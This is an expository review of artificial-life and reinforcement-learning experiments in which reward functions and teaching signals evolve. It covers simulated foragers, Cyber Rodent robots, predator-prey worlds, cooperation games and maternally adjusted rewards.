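An evolved teaching signal can help an agent learn even if the agent would do worse by acting on it directly. Nolfi and Floreano's *Learning and Evolution* describes an experiment in which a small wheeled robot searched for an invisible target. The arena had either dark walls, which the robot detected from about 1 centimetre away, or bright walls, which it detected from about 6. Self-teaching robots did worse at birth than robots that couldn't learn, but better after learning. Their performance dropped when they acted directly on the teaching signal. It also dropped when the researchers replaced either the teaching connections or the inherited starting connections with random ones. The teaching signal therefore worked only with the starting connections that evolved alongside it, much as the forecasting agents'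 evaluators worked only with their own distorted models.

*Good teaching inputs do not correspond to desired responses* (Nolfi and Parisi, 1994) describes a more direct parallel to the useful errors in small-world. Networks learned to produce a desired output better when they were trained towards a different one. A teaching signal changes the agent's behaviour, which determines what the agent encounters next and can learn from. The evolved signals were a compromise between correcting the output and bringing about useful experiences. When the signals could change during learning, they favoured useful experiences early and correction later.

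Both effects depend on how long the agent lives. In *Robustness in the long run*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag repeated the robot experiment in simulation, although they could not fully reproduce the original results. They evolved self-teaching robots over lives of 10 epochs, each a single attempt to find the target, and then let the robots continue for 1,000. Even the best robots ran into a wall in about 400 of those epochs on average, and one began crashing as soon as the first 10 were over. The teaching signal kept changing the robots' connections, but selection had tested its effects only over the first 10 epochs.

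## Early artificial worlds with births and deaths

A program added up the fitness scores of Batali and Grundy's agents and used them to pick parents, although the agents never saw the scores. David Ackley and Michael Littman's 1991 paper *Interactions between learning and evolution* describes a simulated world in which no program scores the agents. Agents use energy as they move and regain it by eating. Those with enough energy reproduce, and those that run out of energy or health die. An agent's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves.

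### Plants, carnivores and two networks

Ackley and Littman published no code and few of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and supplied the missing settings, so the figures below describe their version.

The world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares with plants, trees, walls, carnivores and agents. An agent can store 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 on each move, so with a full store it starves after about 333 moves without food. A plant gives up to 100 units and a corpse up to 50. Each carnivore attack or collision with a wall reduces an agent's health by a tenth of its maximum. Carnivores cannot see an agent in a tree, but the agent has to climb down to move elsewhere. Carnivores can see six squares ahead, while agents can see only four. An agent with at least 60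 units of energy can reproduce, which uses 50 units.

Each agent has an action network, which picks one of four directions to move in, and an evaluation network, which gives the current situation a single score. Both receive the same 28 inputs, 24 of which give the distance to the nearest object of each type in each direction. The others are the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant. The genome sets the 28 connections of the evaluation network, which stay fixed for life. It also sets the starting values of the 56 connections in the action network, which change as the agent learns. Offspring inherit the genome with some mutations, but not what their parents learned.

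The learning signal is the change in the evaluation network's score from one step to the next:

r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

The agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action in that situation if the score has risen, and less likely if it has fallen, regardless of the size of the change. It rehearses each lesson up to 20 times, stopping early once its network produces the successful action or no longer produces the failed one.

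Suppose an evaluation network has a weight of 1 on the nearness of a plant to the north and a weight of 2 on the agent's energy, which is scaled from 0 to 1. The nearness input is 0.5 when the plant is four squares away and rises to 1 when it is on the next square. Each step north therefore raises the network's score by about 0.16, after subtracting the small effect of the energy used, and the agent learns to approach plants.

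Eating a plant can raise or lower the score, depending on how much energy the agent has. When the agent eats the plant and no other is in view to the north, the nearness input drops from 1 to 0, which lowers the score by 1. If the agent had 40 units of energy, the meal fills it up and adds 1.2, for a net rise of 0.2. If it had 60 units, the meal adds only 0.8, so the score falls by 0.2 and the agent learns not to take the last step. An evaluation network that favours the sight of plants can thus teach a half-full agent to stand next to its food without eating it.

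This signal has the same form as a potential-based bonus without discounting, so its rises and falls cancel over any round trip. This cancellation protects the agent less than it would protect a Q-learner, because the agent ignores the size of each change and has no value function to carry a later loss back to earlier actions. If three small rises lead to one large fall, the agent still learns to take the three steps that produced the rises. To guide behaviour well, the evaluation network has to score promising situations highly, as well as good outcomes. It therefore partly serves as a value function, although the agent inherits it and cannot correct it.

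Batali and Grundy object that Ackley and Littman made evaluation too easy by giving their agents inputs for health and energy. To reward eating and punish injury, selection mainly has to make two weights positive. In Batali and Grundy's own worlds, the four binary digits did not indicate which states were good. Ackley and Littman's simulation is limited in what it can explain about how evaluation begins, because its agents started with senses for the two quantities that determine survival. Real animals also sense hunger and injury, but those senses had to evolve.

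### Evolution and learning, together and apart

Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population. In one, agents both evolved and learned. In another they only evolved, and in a third they only learned. The other two were controls, one with agents that had fixed random networks and one with agents that moved at random. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original paper gives no measures of variation or statistical tests for these comparisons.

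They repeated the comparison with 4,000 trials for each kind of population. A trial ended when every agent had died, or after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average survival (steps) | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

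The first two and the last rank in the same order as in the original. Populations with both evolution and learning last 61 steps longer than those with learning alone, a difference nearly six times its standard error and so unlikely to be chance. But populations with learning alone last 109 steps longer than those with fixed networks, and their agents inherit nothing, so selection has not improved their evaluation networks across generations. Roughly two thirds of the best neural populations' advantage over fixed networks therefore doesn't depend on inherited evaluation.

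Random evaluation networks may help because their inputs include health and energy. If random weights are positive as often as negative, about half of the networks give higher evaluations to states with more energy from the start. This would fit Batali and Grundy's objection, though the rebuild did not test networks without those inputs.

More surprisingly, evolution alone did worse than random movement. A trial of 2,000 steps covers few generations because agents must find food before they can breed, so inheritance may do little good in that time. The original simulation ran for far longer. The rebuild is therefore good evidence about the early stages of such populations, but not about how their evaluation networks eventually evolve.

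Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with short lists of rules, which the agent applies in order and can adjust by learning. These populations lasted 1,277 steps on average with evolution and learning, and 1,149 with learning alone, which was still longer than the neural populations lasted with both. In this world, the type of controller affected how long populations lasted more than adding evolution to learning did.

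### How a good instinct can spoil an evaluation

Ackley and Littman also followed one successful population far beyond their usual time limit, until it died out after more than three million steps. Early on, its agents had to learn to approach plants. Their evaluation networks favoured plants, so agents that happened to move towards one learned to do so again. Over many generations, selection then built this behaviour into the action network's starting connections, so newborn agents approached plants without having to learn it, as the Baldwin effect predicts.

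This world suits the Baldwin effect because genes and learning set the same connections, so a mutation can in principle supply at birth anything an agent can learn. Nolfi and Floreano describe experiments by Giles Mayley in which learned behaviour became inborn more readily when learning and evolution searched through similar possibilities, and when learning reduced fitness more. Learning reduces fitness in this world too, because an agent that wanders about for its first hundred steps uses up almost a third of its energy.

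Once the behaviour is inborn, however, the evaluation network matters less. Ackley and Littman called this *shielding*. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe it as a well-adapted, inborn action network protecting a badly adapted learning network from selection. Because the agents do the right thing from birth, those with a poor evaluation network leave almost as many offspring as those with a good one, and mutations can accumulate in the evaluation network.

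For example, agents might be born with a strong tendency to flee from carnivores. Suppose a mutation reverses one weight in the evaluation network, so that the score rises when a carnivore is near. Each escape then lowers the score, which makes the agent slightly less likely to flee next time. If its inborn tendency is strong enough, the agent may still have most of its offspring before it makes a fatal mistake. The mutation can then spread by chance, even though its carriers get worse at surviving as they age.

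Shielding contributed to the long-lived population's extinction. In the imagined case, the reversed weight does little harm as long as the inborn tendency to flee remains strong. If later mutations weaken that tendency, learning can't restore it, because the evaluation network trains agents in the wrong direction. However, the case study covers only one population. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran trials too short to show either shielding or the Baldwin effect, and they leave both to longer runs.

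Batali and Grundy's rating agents showed a milder form of the same weakness, since their evaluation networks matched fitness less closely when the agents also inherited behaviour.

An opposing effect may help to preserve evaluation. Reviewing theoretical work on the Baldwin effect, Morgan (2020) notes that learning can make a useful behaviour appear sooner but slows its genetic fixation, because an animal that reliably learns a behaviour gains little from being born with it. Such an animal still needs a good evaluation to learn from, so selection continues to maintain the evaluation. An inherited reward should therefore be most accurate for things that animals still have to learn about, and least reliable for things they handle by instinct.

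### Agents that learn to stop mating

Ackley and Littman let each agent's learning goal evolve. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, instead uses a reward chosen by the researchers and lets the agents decide when to mate. Its world is a grid of 200 by 200 squares with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. Agents can mate from the age of 1,000 days and live at most 7,300. When two agents agree to mate, each gives a third of its energy to the child.

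A decision tree controls each agent, and the probability of taking each branch depends on the agent's inherited and learned preferences. An agent passes its inherited preferences to its offspring, but its learned preferences start at zero and are lost when it dies. The agents learn by Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next. Half of an agent's choices are random at first, falling to 5% by day 2,000 of its life.

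In the first experiment, a poisonous plant took away twice as much energy as an edible one gave. An agent that ate plants at random would lose, on average, two thirds of a meal's energy per plant. All agents started with the same controller, which looked for food but couldn't tell the two kinds of plant apart. Griffioen and colleagues tried the following arrangements:

| Arrangement | Outcome |
|---|---|
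| Evolution without learning | Extinct after about 1,000 days |
| Learning, every reward equal to the change in energy | Almost extinct after 15,000 days |
| Learning, with a fixed reward of 0, 10,000 or 1,000,000 for mating | Population survives |

With the energy-based reward, agents learned to avoid mating. Most actions used a little energy, but mating used a third of what the agent had, so it usually had the most negative reward. Agents still mated occasionally, because they had to try it before they could learn this and because some of their choices were random. But they reproduced only once every 3,000 days, while the average agent was 1,000 days old.

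An inherited preference for mating could do little to prevent this. The probability of choosing option i is

p(i) = l(i) [1 + g(i)] / Σ l(j) [1 + g(j)]

where l is the learned preference, g is the inherited one, both scaled to add up to 1 over the options, and the sum runs over all options j. If some options have positive learned preferences, the agent treats negative ones as zero. An option with l = 0 then has a probability of zero, however large g is. If all learned preferences are negative, the agent takes the least negative option, which is rarely mating. Selection could have strengthened the inherited preference for thousands of generations without changing either result. In this design, the problem had to be fixed in the reward.

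A fixed reward for mating, which Griffioen and colleagues compare to the pleasure of an orgasm, kept the population alive. Higher rewards led to more mating, and agents also got better at choosing edible plants. Even a reward of exactly 0 was enough to sustain the population, because it left out the energy cost of mating and everything else except eating had a negative reward.

Fitness in this world depends on offspring, and energy is a means to it. The energy-based reward is therefore a proxy for fitness, and the mating reward that corrects it is closer to a fitness-based reward. In the boxes world, by contrast, eating counted as fitness and the search added a reward for something else. The experiment shows how a good proxy for survival can fail when survival and reproduction compete for the same resource. It doesn't show that selection would produce a pleasure in mating, because the experimenters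 added that reward by hand. They suggest putting the size of the reward in the genome so that evolution can set it.

The failure of evolution without learning is also less informative than it looks, because selection had barely begun when the population died out. The oldest agents started at the age of one year, so none could mate before about day 635, and the population was gone by about day 1,000.

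### Survival by doing nothing

In the first experiment, learning helped agents survive because they often chose to do nothing, which saved energy. This was sensible in a world where eating indiscriminately lost energy, but it did not solve the problem the experimenters had set, which was to learn which plants to eat. During the first 1,000 days, learning agents chose edible plants no more often than agents without learning.

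Griffioen and colleagues call this a *hiding effect*, because learning keeps agents with poor inborn controllers alive and so hides the controllers' faults from selection. The reverse happened in Ackley and Littman's world, where good inborn behaviour protected faulty evaluation networks from selection.

To test the idea, they ran a second experiment in which poison took away only as much energy as food gave. Agents that ate at random then lost an average of a ninth of a meal's energy per plant, and populations survived with or without learning. Those without learning improved their choice of plants faster, stored more energy and mated more often. Learning therefore kept a population going when evolution alone couldn't, but otherwise slowed evolution. Later in the run, agents without learning got worse again at choosing plants. Their numbers had reached the experimenters' limit and they had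 large stores of energy, so selection favoured mating more than careful eating.

### Robots that evolve help for their learning

The Cyber Rodent project, run by Kenji Doya and colleagues, applied similar ideas to small mobile robots. Its stated goal was to understand the origins of reward and affective systems by building agents that have to preserve and reproduce themselves. *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007) describes each robot as 22 centimetres long and 1.75 kilograms in weight, with a camera and a magnetic jaw that grips battery packs. Two robots can mate by exchanging their genomes as infrared signals.

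Evolution needs more than a few individuals, so each robot hosts a population of virtual agents that take turns controlling it. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007) let these agents reproduce only by mating, with a probability that depended on their current energy and without any program ranking them. Most of the evolution took place in simulation, where the method did about as well as conventional selection by a central program.

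Elfwing and Doya (2014) describe a later version in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*. Four simulated robots share an arena 2.5 metres square, and each hosts 20 agents. An agent's life consists of three turns controlling its robot, each 400 steps long, for a total of 288 seconds. Each genome has 51 numbers. Five of them set an inborn network that controls when the agent looks for batteries or a mate. Another 42 set additional rewards for these behaviours, and the last four set learning parameters, such as how much the agent explores.

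The designers fixed the basic rewards at 1 for capturing a battery and 1 for mating. The evolved rewards were potential-based bonuses, which under standard conditions can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Selection could thus make it easier for an agent to learn how to reach a mate, but the designers had already made mating rewarding. An inborn network chose between food and mating, and learning only improved each behaviour once the network had selected it, so these agents could not unlearn mating as Griffioen and colleagues' agents did.

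*Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (Doya and Taniguchi, 2019) reports that, within these limits, selection had produced different reward functions for the sight of a battery and the sight of another robot after 40 simulated generations. The bonuses depended on the object's distance and the angle at which the robot saw it. In Elfwing's simulations, the bonuses for mating also varied between runs, so different reward functions can serve the same purpose.

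The learning parameters evolved along with the rewards. In the 2007 experiments, the parameter for random exploration soon fell to zero, so agents always took the action with the highest estimate. Across 20 runs, populations that mated more often had a lower value for another parameter, which determines how strongly a reward affects the estimates for actions taken several steps earlier. Elfwing takes the number of matings as a sign of how good the mating bonuses were. When bonuses mark each useful step, an agent has less need to search at random or to trace a late reward back to the actions that led to it.

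Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, tested the same combination on other tasks. One was the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The best evolved solution improved early performance more than tenfold and reached a reliable policy over 60 times as fast. Rewards and learning parameters evolved in simulation also worked on real Cyber Rodents, which learned to forage about as well as the simulated ones.

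Faster learning directly affected reproduction. In the 2014 experiments, agents had about one more offspring for each step (0.24 seconds) cut from the time they needed to mate. The populations also settled on different ways to divide their time. *Foragers* went for a visible battery unless they could see another robot's face, while *trackers* sometimes waited behind a robot until it turned round. Of 70 populations, 33 were mainly foragers, 28 were mainly trackers, and nine were mixed. In one mixed population, the two types were equally fit when about a quarter of the agents were foragers, because foragers did better when there were many trackers to wait for them.

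Agents in one population can thus inherit different priorities without either type being maladaptive. Elfwing and Doya's foragers and trackers differed in the inborn network that chooses between behaviours, but both types received the same basic rewards for a battery and for a mating. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let the reward for food itself evolve.

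## Evolved rewards for food, effort, company and danger

The agents in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation start with reward weights close to zero. As in Ackley and Littman's world, no program ranks the agents or picks the parents, so a liking for food can spread only through births and deaths. An agent whose rewards lead it to feed well lives longer and has more offspring.

### An energy budget

The agents are discs in a flat, walled world, and each moves using a motor on either side of its body. It senses the type and distance of the nearest objects in a 120-degree arc ahead. It eats by touching food with the front of its body, and each item adds 1 unit of energy. An agent uses 0.001 units per step to stay alive and up to about 0.0023 more to run its motors. An active agent uses 0.002 to 0.003 units per step in total, so it needs to eat an item every 330 to 500 steps.

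At every step an agent has a small probability of dying, which has two parts. One part rises along an S-shaped curve as the agent's energy runs down. The other grows with age, from two in ten million per step at birth to about 55 times that after a million steps, which is roughly the longest life Kanagawa and Doya expect. The probability of giving birth at any step is

b(e) = 0.0004 / (1 + exp(−0.1 e))

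where e is the parent's energy. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the text beside it explains that births become likelier as energy rises.) Even a very well-fed agent has a child only about once in 2,500 steps. Agents reproduce without mating. The child appears near its parent and takes 40% of the parent's energy.

The child also inherits its parent's reward function:

r = w_food n + 0.01 w_act |a|

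Here n is the number of items the agent eats at that step and |a| is the strength of its push. The two weights stay fixed for life, but at each birth both change by a random amount. Half of these changes are smaller than 0.02, but about one in eighty is larger than 1, so a child can differ sharply from its parent. Both weights must stay between −10 and 10.

The child inherits nothing that its parent learned. Its policy is a small neural network that starts with random connections. The child updates the network every 1,024 steps by proximal policy optimization, a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

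Kanagawa and Doya tuned how much energy the agents used so that populations would survive. When they doubled the energy used to stay alive, nine out of ten populations died out within about a million steps, and all ten did when they doubled the energy used for pushing.

### Food and effort

The main experiment had five runs of about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. By the end, almost all food weights were positive in every run, and most were above 4. Mutation alone would have made them negative as often as positive, so five positive runs out of five would happen by chance one time in 32. But food weights also became positive in two other versions of the world, so chance is a poor explanation.

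The weights for effort became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya had expected negative weights, since a dislike of effort saves energy. They suggest that a reward for moving helps the young explore, because a newborn that has never eaten would otherwise have nothing to learn from.

Their lifespan figures support this. The average agent lived about 6,300 steps, long enough for only six policy updates, and ate about one item per 1,000 steps. That barely supplies the energy needed to stay alive, so a typical agent must have lived mostly on the energy it got from its parent and died before it could feed itself properly. In such short lives, anything that gets a newborn moving is valuable. The same reward can harm an adult that already forages well, and Kanagawa and Doya propose letting rewards change between childhood and adulthood. They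 did not test whether the positive weights help the young in particular.

The reward formula may explain why the positive weights were large and the negative ones small. A full push has a strength of about 113, so it earns 1.13 times the effort weight at every step. With a weight of 1, an agent pushing at full strength earns more than 1,100 in the time an average agent takes to find one item of food. This reward is the same in every direction, even against a wall, so food can still influence where the agent goes.

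A penalty for effort must stay small, because an agent can avoid it by lying still. Suppose food has the highest possible weight, 10, and each item takes 400 steps of full effort to find. If the effort weight is more negative than about −0.02, the agent earns more reward by staying where it is until it starves.

### Worlds too easy for rewards to evolve

Kanagawa and Doya then changed how hard it was to find food. In one version, they shrank the world to three quarters of its area but supplied food at the same rate. Agents there ate 4.5 times as much per step and lived about 121,000 steps on average. Food weights became slightly positive but rarely large, and effort weights showed no clear trend. In another version, food gathered around the centre of the world, and the rewards hardly evolved. Children appear near their parents, so a child whose parent lived among the food started life there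 too, whatever its rewards.

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that too much food can stop rewards from evolving, because agents survive with almost any reward function. Selection then has few differences in fitness to act on, as was also the case with Dabney and Barto's agents with random rewards, which hardly ever ate.

Long lives may also be part of the explanation. Agents in the small world lived about 19 times as long as those in the main experiment, and the simulation never held more than 200 agents at once, so ten million steps contained far fewer births and mutations. A comparison over equal numbers of generations would show how much of the difference is due to easy food.

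Harder worlds gave clearer results. In a larger world, food weights were again positive, and effort weights were somewhat lower than in the main experiment. In another, the food supply moved to a different corner after every 1,000 items eaten. Agents there lived about as long and ate about as much as in the main experiment, but their effort weights were mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya think learning mattered more when the food kept moving, and that this favoured rewards that save energy.

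### Poor food and poison

In further runs, some of the food supplied only 0.2 units of energy, or was poisonous and took energy away. Kanagawa and Doya give the energy lost to poison as 0.4 units in one part of the paper and 0.6 in another. The agents' sensors distinguished these items from normal food, and each type had its own reward weight.

The weight for normal food became strongly positive, as before. The weight for poor food was often negative but positive in other runs, although eating poor food always brought a gain. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of poor food might keep agents searching for better food, but the evidence that it serves any purpose is weak because the sign of the weight varied between runs.

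More surprisingly, the weight for poison became positive in most runs, though it stayed below the weight for normal food. One reason may be that eating poison did too little harm to noticeably reduce an agent's number of offspring, so selection against a taste for it was weak. The world had room for 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, so an agent that ate whatever it met would still gain 0.60 or 0.65 units per item on average, depending on which figure for the poison is right. In Griffioen and colleagues' first world, by contrast, agents that ate indiscriminately lost energy.

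Kanagawa and Doya compare the unstable weights to personal preferences, which vary while the most important reward stays the same. On this evidence, an evolved reward need not have the right sign, even for something that always harms the agent.

### Predators

A later version of the simulation adds predators, which also learn and evolve. Each predator uses about ten times as much energy as a prey agent and must store at least 260 units before it is likely to reproduce, compared with about 30 for prey. Both species inherit reward weights for eating, effort, seeing prey and seeing predators. A prey agent with a negative weight for seeing predators receives a negative reward when it sees one, before it has suffered any harm.

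Punishment at the sight of a predator is useful because an agent can't learn from an attack that kills it. Selection can solve this problem because agents that happen to avoid predators survive to reproduce. A prey agent sees only what is in front of it, so it can end the punishment by turning its back. This may do little harm, since turning away is also how an escape begins.

Prey often evolved negative weights for predators, but prey with positive weights lived alongside them in all five runs of the main experiment. Positive weights were more common in two runs, and negative weights dominated in two others. The remaining run had two distinct lineages. One was strongly attracted to other prey and had little aversion to predators. The other had a stronger aversion to predators and replaced the first after a period of coexistence.

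Attraction to predators tended to evolve together with attraction to other prey, in populations whose predators had only a weak reward for seeing prey. If predators don't seek out prey, approaching one is less dangerous. Attraction to other prey keeps agents in groups, which may protect them because a predator can eat only some of the members.

Predators with larger mouths catch prey more easily, and prey that faced them evolved a stronger aversion to predators. More of these prey also evolved an attraction to one another. The predators' own reward weight for eating was highest when their mouths were small and became negative when their mouths were large, so large-mouthed predators inherited a penalty for eating even though they had to eat to survive.

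One possible explanation is that restraint preserves the prey. In one run with large mouths, the predators evolved high weights for eating and for seeing prey. The prey population then crashed, and the predators died out after about two million steps. But a predator that holds back leaves more food for its rivals, so restraint should be a disadvantage within a population. The pattern could still arise because populations of greedy predators die out and only the others remain to be measured. A predator with a large mouth may also catch enough prey by accident that its reward for eating hardly matters, much as food weights hardly mattered where food was plentiful.

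### More food, less fear

The food supply also affected the prey's rewards. The experiment compared three food regrowth rates, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Faster regrowth ultimately benefited the predators, whose numbers rose while the number of prey fell.

More predators did not lead to more aversion. In the richest world, most prey had a positive weight for seeing predators. Aversion differed little between the poorest world, which averaged 18 predators, and the middle one, which averaged 23. The number of predators therefore poorly predicts how strongly selection favours avoiding them.

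When food was scarce, prey were more likely to have a negative reward weight for other prey, since they had to compete for it. Stronger predators had the opposite effect. Whether an agent inherits a liking for company therefore depends on whether competitors or predators threaten it more.

Extinctions were frequent in the richest world, and the comparison used only five of its 13 runs, compared with five of six in the poorest world. If some combinations of rewards made extinction more likely, the surviving populations would be a biased sample of what evolves when food is plentiful.

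### An attraction to pitfalls

Another experiment replaced the predators with pitfalls that stayed in one place and took 10 units of energy from any agent that fell in. Two of the seven populations died out. In the other five, the weight for pitfalls became positive, so agents inherited an attraction to something that harmed them and had no direct benefit.

Food had accumulated around the pitfalls, presumably because agents ate what was in the safer areas first, so an agent that went near a pitfall was more likely to find food. Many agents died there, but a fall was not always fatal, and some productive foragers survived three or four. The reward weight for pitfalls therefore reflected the food usually found nearby as well as the damage from falling.

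The agents' reward function had only one weight for pitfalls, so selection could not produce both a reward for approaching the food around a pitfall and a punishment for falling in. With a separate weight for damage, the agents might have evolved something closer to pain while still searching for food near pitfalls.

The weights for other agents became negative in these runs, whereas prey sometimes evolved an attraction to each other. One interpretation is that predators favour fear because they chase their victims, kill them and multiply. Pitfalls do none of these reliably, and they also had food around them. Because these factors all changed at once, the experiment can't show which matters most, but it does show that harm alone is not enough to produce an inherited aversion. It doesn't settle whether such an aversion should count as fear.

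### A reward for other agents' apples

In the predator study, company affected fitness mainly through food and safety. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) studied a harder case, in which an agent helps others even though doing so leaves it worse off. The experiments used two five-player games, each lasting 1,000 steps.

In *Cleanup*, players collect apples from a field, but apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clean a distant water supply. Cleaning earns no points, so each player does best if the others clean. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster where more apples are left, and they don't grow back in an area where the players have picked them all. Each player gains by picking quickly, but the group gets more if everyone holds back. In both games a player can also fine another, which takes 1 point from the first player and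 50 from the second.

Each agent learns from its own points plus an intrinsic reward u, which depends on how well all the players have done lately:

u = v₁ max(0, W₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, W₂·f + b₂)

The list f contains a running total of each player's points, with the agent's own total first. Totals shrink by 2.5% per step, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. The numbers in v, W and b are inherited, can mutate, and determine whether an agent finds other players' success pleasant, unpleasant or irrelevant. Unlike Kanagawa and Doya's agents, these agents also inherited learned behaviour, because the program copied the trained networks of successful agents.

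Without intrinsic rewards, groups scored a total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what they get when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Wang and colleagues then gave each of 50 agents its own evolving reward function and grouped the agents at random. This did not help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. An agent that is rewarded when other players collect apples spends time cleaning, while a selfish agent in the same group stays in the field and collects more, so it has higher fitness and its reward function spreads.

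Two changes solved the problem. In the first, the program measured how cooperative each agent had recently been and grouped similar agents together. Cooperators then benefited from each other's work, and scores became very high. Grouping had no effect on agents without an intrinsic reward, so both grouping and the intrinsic reward were necessary.

In the second, the reward functions evolved as a separate population. For each game, the program chose five players at random and gave them all one reward function from that population. It scored the reward function by the group's total points and each player's behaviour by that player's own points. Because all five had the same rewards, none could gain by being more selfish than the others. These groups did as well as the sorted ones, and as well as agents from earlier work that had a hand-designed dislike of inequality.

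The evolved functions differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two terms almost disappeared, leaving a simple reward for other players' success. In Harvest, both terms were large and had opposite signs. Two such terms can make the reward rise with the group's recent harvest up to a point and then fall, which would discourage picking too fast. Wang and colleagues also think that Harvest needed a more complex function to prevent overuse. Simply rewarding other players' success was therefore not the best option in both games.

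All of this assumes that every agent has access to the exact number of points the others have earned. Animals have to judge how others are doing from outward signs, which can be missing or deceptive. Assigning one reward function to a whole group also differs from ordinary inheritance. Wang and colleagues suggest that in humans it may correspond to a shared cultural norm.

Relatives share reward functions to some extent because they share genes. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) gave agents a reward equal to their own payoff plus each partner's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes they share. If helping lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, it increases the agent's reward when c is less than b times that fraction. This is Hamilton's rule, the standard biological condition for helping relatives.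 If c is 1 and b is 2, an agent with six genes should help partners that share at least four of them.

Q-learners with this reward learned to cooperate at about the level of relatedness the rule predicts. But Rosseau and colleagues wrote the concern for relatives into the reward themselves, so their result doesn't show whether selection would produce such a reward.

In a mathematical model from a project report by Jia (2026), the emotional traits of fear, shame and guilt evolve together under the influence of social learning, institutions and the mental burden of having them. Emotions that support cooperation evolve only when selfish behaviour is sufficiently constrained. Populations first become more prosocial and then diverge, with fear, shame or guilt dominant depending on their institutions. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a reward for others' success spread only when the arrangement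 of the groups kept selfish agents from exploiting it.

### Rewards that mothers adjust

Random mutation changes rewards slowly, and a population may die out before a better reward function appears. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) tested a faster method, in which a mother's experience changes the rewards she passes on.

The creatures in this simulation live up to 200 seconds, eat plants and one another, and mate by touching. Their starting rewards are 0.3 for each unit of food, 1 for each offspring and 0.3 for each coin they pick up. They lose 1 for dying early. Coins have no use, and collecting them takes time and energy.

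Each creature inherits these weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward of each type it should have collected by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares its totals with these expectations. If it has earned more than expected from coins, for example, it raises the coin weight and the expectation by a small fixed step before passing them on. If it has earned less, it lowers both. The weight for pain and early death never changes and serves as a reference for the others.

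This rule operates regardless of what is good for the creature, so a mother who spends her life collecting useless coins passes on a stronger taste for them. The rule works because such mothers have fewer offspring. Suppose two mothers have the same coin weight. One collects more coins than expected and has one child, while the other collects fewer and has three. The first mother's child inherits a weight one step higher and the other three inherit a weight one step lower, so the average weight falls by half a step from one generation to the next. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

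All the creatures share a single learned policy, which their combined experience keeps updating. A creature with a low coin weight therefore shifts the shared policy slightly but avoids coins no more than its neighbours do. Random mutations in the coin weight would give their carriers almost no advantage or disadvantage, so ordinary selection could hardly act on them. The mothers' adjustments have to take the place of selection by turning differences in experience into inherited differences in reward. The experiment is closer to cultural inheritance than to the evolution of Kanagawa and Doya's agents, each of which has its own policy and passes on nothing it has learned.

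Bailey first found that populations with a fixed policy survived when up to 30 new coins appeared every ten seconds and always collapsed at 50 or more. The main test began with 10 coins per ten seconds and raised the supply steadily. After 10,000 seconds, the supply had reached 107 in the slower version and 150 in the faster one. The table shows how many populations survived to the end of the test, at 20,000 seconds.

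| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned policy and body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned policy and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learned policy, rewards and body genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone only delayed the collapse, from about 6,200 seconds to about 10,000 in the slower version. With a fixed reward of 0.3 per coin, four coins are worth more than the penalty for an early death. A creature could have earned more in the long run by living longer and having more offspring, but no population learned this in time. When mothers could adjust the rewards, the average reward per coin in surviving populations fell to 0.03 or 0.04. The creatures still picked up nearby coins, but did not give up food or mates for them.

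In the slower version, agents whose bodies could evolve along with their rewards became smaller, shorter-lived and much more numerous, until their populations could collect nearly all the coins without collapsing. In the faster version, populations whose bodies could evolve died out. Bailey suggests that random changes to the body did more harm than good at first, and that the extra strain killed the populations before their rewards had adjusted.

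Bailey then made the coins useful or harmful. When they acted as vitamins, which supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, the weight for coins rose to the maximum of 1 and the weight for food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less. All 12 populations survived. When the coins were a weak poison and the supply rose slowly, nine of 12 populations survived, with a weight for coins of about 0.01. With a stronger poison and a faster rise, all 12 died out. Bailey attributes this to the faster rise, but the stronger poison also drained four times as much energy, so either change could have caused the extinctions.

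The surviving populations mostly avoided the poison, even though its reward weight stopped near zero rather than becoming a punishment. They already had reason to avoid it because it drained their energy and made them less likely to earn the reward for offspring. As in the runs with Kanagawa and Doya's poison, the sign of a single weight does not reliably show whether something harms the agent.

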